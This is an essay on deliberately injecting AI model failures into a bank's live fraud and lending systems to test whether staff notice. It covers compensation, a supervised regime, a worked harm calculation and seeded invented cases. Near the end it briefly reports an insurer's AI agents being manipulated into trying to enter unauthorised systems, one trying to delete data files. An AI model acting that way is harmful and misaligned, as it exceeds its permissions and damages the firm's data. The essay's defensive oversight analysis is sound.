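What the bank does to its customers is much milder than an infection, which is why the size of the harm matters so much, and whether the bank can undo it.

### Are refunds and reversals enough?

| Harm | What the bank can put right | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses a loan | Reconsider the application with the working model | The flat has gone to another buyer, or the applicant has taken a dearer loan elsewhere |
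| It blocks a card payment | Release the card and apologise | The customer has missed the train |
| It misses a fraud | Refund the money | The thief keeps it, and the customer has spent days worrying |

In a test, unlike a real failure, the bank knows exactly which decisions it corrupted, so it can contact the affected customers without waiting for them to complain. Lost money is also often the easiest harm to repair. Banks in the UK and the EU generally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, whatever caused the fraud, so a customer whose card details were stolen should get the money back whether or not the failure was deliberate.

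Compensating customers also gives the bank a reason to keep the test small. If Osterby had to cover every loss and pay something extra for the trouble, it would think harder about whether the test needed a full day or only four hours.

Still, compensation doesn't replace consent. The customer had no chance to refuse, whatever the sum, and the bank sets the amount. The AI Act's testing rules require consent, reversible decisions and liability for damage, which suggests that none of these was meant to make up for the lack of another. Compensation also works only if the bank tells customers what happened. A bank that quietly refunds €400 and blames a "technical problem" has repaid the money but misled the customer about why it was missing.

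Refunds and a frank letter might be enough when a deliberate failure blocks a payment that the customer can make again ten minutes later, provided the bank had already learned all it could from harmless tests. They aren't enough for loans, where a wrong refusal can change where somebody lives. The hard cases are in between, because the bank can see the size of a payment but not what depends on it, such as whether €15 is for a pizza or a child's medicine.

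## What would a supervised regime for injecting AI failures look like?

No financial authority appears to have proposed supervising the deliberate injection of AI failures into live services, but several people inside and outside finance have proposed parts of such a regime.

### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal in finance is in Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). UK regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption the firm could accept. Firms usually treat it as a length of time, so a fraud model that keeps running but gives wrong answers never breaches it. Shelby wants firms to extend the tolerance to correctness and define in advance "how bad is too bad". For example, a bank might treat its fraud model as having failed once fewer than one in ten of the payments it blocks turn out to be fraudulent.

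Shelby also wants firms to practise working without the AI, because a fallback isn't a safeguard without staff who can run it. In one of the paper's examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a model. If it didn't keep the rules, it has nothing to switch back to. A bank in that position would discover the problem while preparing a test, before anyone had caused a fault. Shelby doesn't ask authorities to supervise these exercises or suggest causing failures in live services.

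Among regulators, India's central bank has come closest to such a regime. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft from June, says firms should plan for models that fail, underperform or become unavailable, and have a manual or backup alternative. A committee of the central bank has also recommended regular drills to test how well firms cope with AI failures, according to Mondaq's *RBI's move toward ethical and responsible AI in financial sector*. Neither document requires the drills to affect real decisions, and the draft guidance tells firms not to use any model that harms consumers, which would be hard to reconcile with injecting faults into live systems.

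Outside finance, the most detailed plan is in *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about chemical plants, where AI increasingly chooses the settings and sorts the alarms. A plant would have to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI. Staff would hold drills with the AI switched off, and managers would record how long operators took to stabilize the plant by hand (the suggested target is 30 minutes). Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, while people compared its suggestions with their own decisions. These drills cover an AI that stops or that staff already distrust, but they don't test whether anyone would notice that it was wrong.

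Other proposals address that gap. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a person officially checks the AI but can't really exercise judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority to overrule the machine. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes trials that observe people and AI working together during normal operation, a controlled error and recovery. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" as an option in *Human review*. A firm would give a reviewer who disagrees with the AI deliberately misleading information, to check that the person's judgement affects the outcome. This is close to fault injection, but the advice is optional and the regulator doesn't supervise the exercise.

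International guidance is more general. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published 12 voluntary practices for AI adoption in October. They include regular testing and human oversight, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Under the June draft, firms would include AI-related cyber and technology risks in their exercises, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

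Nobody has combined these pieces with the procedures of a threat-led test, so the design below is inferred from the rules for those tests.

### What to keep, adapt and replace

| Part of a threat-led test | In a test of AI failures |
|---|---|
| Control team | Keep, and add someone who can switch the model off |
| Scope approved by the board | Keep, and have the board approve the limit on harm too |
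| Independent testers | Keep, but require experience with AI models |
| Right to halt | Keep, and add an automatic stop |
| Plan for fixes | Keep, and repeat the same fault to check the fix |
| Attestation | Keep, and add how many customers the test affected |
| Threat intelligence | Adapt into a record of past AI failures |
| Blue team | Adapt to include business staff and the people who check models |
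| Flags | Adapt into measurements, such as the time taken to notice |
| Leg-ups for testers | Adapt into hints for defenders |
| Ban on intentionally compromising critical functions | Replace with a cap on permitted harm |

Most of the parts in the top half of the table exist because live testing is dangerous, whatever its purpose. The main change is that the board has to approve more. DORA tests always need the board's approval for their scope, but not for their safety measures. When a bank knows its test will cause some wrong decisions, the board should have to approve how many.

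The testers' independence also matters, because the team that built a fraud model would tend to choose failures it had already thought of, and it has probably built checks for those. Engineers do sometimes cause faults in their own bank's live systems, and QA Financial's *How chaos testing at Starling Bank pushed resilience into production* describes one British bank that does this, but with ordinary software faults.

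The plan for fixes could be better than in a threat-led test because engineers can repeat a fault exactly. If Osterby changes its review process in May, the testers can inject the same fault in June and compare the results. They should also inject a fault that staff haven't seen.

Threat intelligence needs the most rewriting, because the bank needs a history of how models like its own have failed instead of a study of likely attackers. The provider could draw on the bank's incident log, its customers' complaints, the supplier's release notes and published catalogues of faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a catalogue of real faults in deep-learning systems, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) cites one for groups of AI agents that work together. The European Commission's rules let an authority supply a general picture of the threats to its country's financial sector as a starting point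 for the provider. An authority that receives incident reports from hundreds of firms could do the same for AI failures, without naming anyone.

The defenders would change too. At Osterby they would be the fraud analysts, call-centre staff, security staff and the model-risk team (who check the bank's models independently of their builders). Shelby observes that the people responsible for model risk and those responsible for keeping services running rarely share a register of what they look after. A test that made both groups work on the same failure might be useful for that reason alone.

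In a threat-led test the testers may get stuck, but here the defenders are more likely to. Suppose Osterby's fault reaches its limit before anyone notices it. The program stops, and the control team tells the analysts that something was wrong with the model that afternoon, but not what. The analysts then work from the afternoon's records, and the bank measures how long they take to find the cause and decide to use the simpler rules. Without the hint, the bank would learn that its staff didn't notice the fault, but not what they would have done next.

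### Counting the harm: a worked example

A test that makes real decisions wrong can't comply with the ban on compromising critical functions. A cap on harm would have to replace the ban, and the difficulty is deciding how high to set it.

Suppose Osterby picks a quiet Sunday evening, when its fraud model screens 6,000 payments an hour. The testers place a small program in front of the model. For 1% of payments, chosen at random, the program sets the customer's account age to zero, so long-standing customers look new and the model overestimates their fraud risk. The fault lasts two hours.

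1. The model screens 12,000 payments, and 1% of them, or **120**, carry the fault.
2. The model decides 30% of those wrongly, which makes **36** errors.
3. The analysts catch 60% of the errors by looking at the blocked payment and releasing it within ten minutes.
4. The other 40%, or about **14**, reach customers, whose payments fail.

Nearly all of the errors are legitimate payments that the model blocked. In the earlier example only one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent, so a group of 120 probably contains none.

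The program can count the errors it causes as it runs by scoring each of the 120 payments twice, once with the altered data and once with the true data, and checking whether the decisions differ. It can then stop at a set number of errors and release any wrongly blocked payment that nobody has dealt with after ten minutes. That would turn most of the 14 failures into delays, although some customers will have given up by then.

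Osterby should cap injected errors at 36 rather than failed payments at 14. The 14 depends on how many errors the analysts catch, which is what the bank is trying to find out. If they caught none, all 36 would reach customers. The bank could also exclude pharmacies, large payments and customers it knows to be vulnerable, but it would then learn nothing about those cases. Even so, 14 people who never agreed to the test might have a payment fail, so a bank would want its regulator's agreement first.

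Osterby's analysts caught about 22 of the 36 errors, or roughly 60%. With so few errors, chance has a large effect on that rate. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the catch rate and n is the number of errors. With p at 0.6 and n at 36, the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 44% to 76%. A supervisor might be content with 76% but alarmed by 44%.

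The only way to narrow the range is to cause more errors:

| Margin of error | Errors needed | Payments exposed | Duration at 1% | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 36 | 120 | 2 hours | 14 |
| 10 points | 92 | about 310 | 5 hours | 37 |
| 8 points | 144 | 480 | 8 hours | 58 |
| 5 points | 369 | 1,230 | about 20 hours | 148 |

Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many errors and so harms four times as many people.

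Checking for improvement is harder still. If Osterby repeats the test a year later and its analysts catch 80%, the bank couldn't be confident that they had improved, because with 36 errors in each test, the margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 21 points.

The true margins are probably wider than these. The formula assumes that each error has an independent chance of being caught, but only two analysts were on duty that Sunday. If one was good and the other was overloaded, the result reflects those two people on one evening more than it reflects the bank. Spreading the 120 payments over several weeks would help, without burdening customers any more. It would also make the test less conspicuous, because at the blocking rate in the earlier example the model would block about 34 payments in those two hours, and 36 more would roughly double the list.

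A bank that only wants to know whether its checks are terrible can run a much smaller test. If the analysts really caught 60% of errors, the chance of their missing the first five in a row would be about 1%. Osterby could agree beforehand to stop the test if that happened. Five customers would have been affected, and there would be a clear reason to act.

This method works worst for missed frauds. The model in the earlier example catches 700 frauds in every million payments, so the testers would have to expose about 51,000 payments to make it miss 36 frauds it would otherwise catch. At 60 exposed payments an hour, that would take five weeks, and any of those frauds that the staff also missed would be a theft.

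### Invented cases in real work

Airports have a similar problem, since a baggage screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many countries require threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to raise the alarm, and the system then reveals that the threat was fake. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take more training.

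Osterby could do the same with invented customers. Its testers would open accounts, give them a few years of believable history and have them make ordinary payments to other accounts that the bank owns. The program would make the model give wrong decisions on some of these payments, and the cases would arrive in the analysts' queue among the real ones. If an analyst phoned the "customer", someone on the control team would answer. If the analyst got the decision wrong, no money would leave the bank.

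Analysts' time, rather than harm to customers, then limits the number of cases. The bank in the earlier example blocks 2,800 payments a day, so 28 invented cases a day would add 1% to the queue. In about two weeks the bank would have the 369 errors it needs for a margin of five points, and no customer's payment would have failed. At five minutes each, the invented cases would take about 31 hours of the analysts' time, so real customers in the queue would wait a little longer. The bank could also use invented thefts to measure missed frauds, which it could hardly do with the live fault.

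Research on this practice suggests that it changes people's performance as well as measuring it. People who search for something rare tend to miss it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a remedy on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one ordinary screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 extra screens to 250 ordinary ones and told the students afterwards whether each extra screen had contained a T, the students missed fewer Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed rare.

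In later experiments, when the students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter the extra screens had shown more often. Eye tracking suggested that the extra screens drew their attention to items resembling that letter, rather than making them search more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues concluded that the extra screens worked by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit.

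People who check an AI that is nearly always right are in much the same position, so this is encouraging for banks that seed invented errors. But if Osterby seeds only payments with a blank country, its analysts may get better at spotting blank countries and nothing else. Banks should therefore base the mix of cases on the record of past failures.

If seeding makes analysts more alert, it will also make the catch rate during a two-week test higher than in an ordinary fortnight. Airports avoid this by seeding continuously, and a bank could do the same. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough to keep people alert, because in the students' experiment one screen in six was an extra. Letters on a screen are also much simpler than payments, and students who get course credit for an hour's work may not behave like analysts on a night shift.

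The other weakness is that the fakes may be unrealistic. Some threat images show visual glitches or put objects in implausible places, which could make the system less effective, so Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of them in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). An invented customer could also look fake, for example if he has never bought petrol or returned a pair of shoes. Analysts who learned to recognise the fakes would score well without being good at their job.

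Invented cases measure whether staff catch a particular wrong decision, but like the made-up payments in scenario-X, they can't show how long staff take to notice that a model has got worse overall.

### Would copies teach enough?

The hardest objection to live faults seems to be that the bank could learn the same things from a copy of its system. Researchers already inject faults into AI systems this way. *ReliabilityBench* applies chaos engineering to AI agents under simulated conditions, and *When Messages Go Wrong* mentions a tool called AgentChaos that alters the replies an agent receives from its model. For software, the objection is mostly right. Osterby can usually use a good copy to find out whether its payment system switches to the simpler rules when the model gives no answer.

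*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of practitioners' writing on chaos engineering, reports that they think only the live environment guarantees the most realistic behaviour in a failure. This is opinion rather than a measured comparison, and people who run such tests presumably believe in them. A copy of the live system also has no analysts with 40 other cases waiting and no customers on the phone.

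Invented cases reach the analysts without affecting customers. A bank could also use a false report to test whether staff notice failures through routine monitoring, which is slower. Osterby's model would keep working properly, but the weekly monitoring report would show that only 4% of blocked payments were fraudulent, down from 25%. The bank would learn whether anyone reads the report and whether that person is allowed to act on it. The control team would have to step in before anyone switched off the working model. The bank could then use a copy of the model to check whether its real monitoring would have produced that report.

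The harmless exercises leave little that only a live fault can show. The main thing left is how long a bank takes to notice a problem that its reports don't reveal and that it has to learn about from customers. This is also the most harmful thing to test, because customers have to suffer before they complain. An authority should therefore require the harmless exercises first, and allow a live fault only if the bank can name a question they left open.

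### Can anyone stop the harm in time?

Shelby warns that when an AI acts by itself, its errors spread at machine speed before a person can intervene. In the worked example, suppose the control team needs five minutes to notice trouble and stop the fault. If the fault affected every payment, the model would decide 500 payments in that time and get 150 wrong. If it affected only 1% of payments, the model would get one or two wrong. Limiting the share of payments affected therefore protects customers far more than a fast reaction does, and the limit works even if the person who can stop the fault doesn't respond.

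The reply fails when one wrong decision leads to others. A blocked payment can make the rent late, which may lead to a fee. An AI agent that moves money may trigger other agents, so the effects may spread beyond the original 1%. In a case study that DIGIT describes, a life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Capping the number of errors doesn't help much if a single error can do that, so a bank should test such agents on copies of its systems. AI trading should also be tested on copies. The Bank of England is still exploring "kill switches" for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

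### What if many banks share the model?

Osterby can alter its own data or scores without touching the model that Kestrel's other banks use. Shelby recommends that firms put a layer of their own software between themselves and an outside model so that they can replace the supplier more easily. That layer would also be a natural place to inject and remove a fault.

Part of the objection still stands. Osterby can imitate the effects of a bad model update, but it has to guess what they would be, and its guess may be too mild. A central test could help. The UK is considering a common testing regime for the general-purpose AI models that banks use, according to The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026). If it went ahead, testers could damage a copy of a shared model in various ways, record how its answers changed and give the results to every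 bank that relies on it. Each bank would then inject realistic errors to test its own staff.

### Do supervisors have the skill?

The European Commission expects test managers to be able to advise firms and challenge what the testers propose, which in a threat-led test requires knowing how intruders work. A manager overseeing the Sunday test would need to recognize that 36 errors are too few to distinguish a good team from a mediocre one, that two analysts don't represent the whole department, and that the model mustn't learn from the corrupted payments. Few career cyber security specialists will have had to think about these things.

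Some of this expertise is growing. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme treats governance, human checks, and controls on inputs and outputs as parts of the AI system, along with the model, according to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks as regulators shift from warnings*. A fault injection would test roughly the same parts. The FCA has also been trying out AI on live financial-crime data, which should teach its staff something about how such systems fail. But helping a few firms introduce AI is a much smaller job than approving deliberate failures at dozens of banks.

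The shortage is a good reason to start with invented cases. A supervisor who misjudges one of those exercises gets a misleading catch rate and can order another, whereas misjudging a live fault harms customers.
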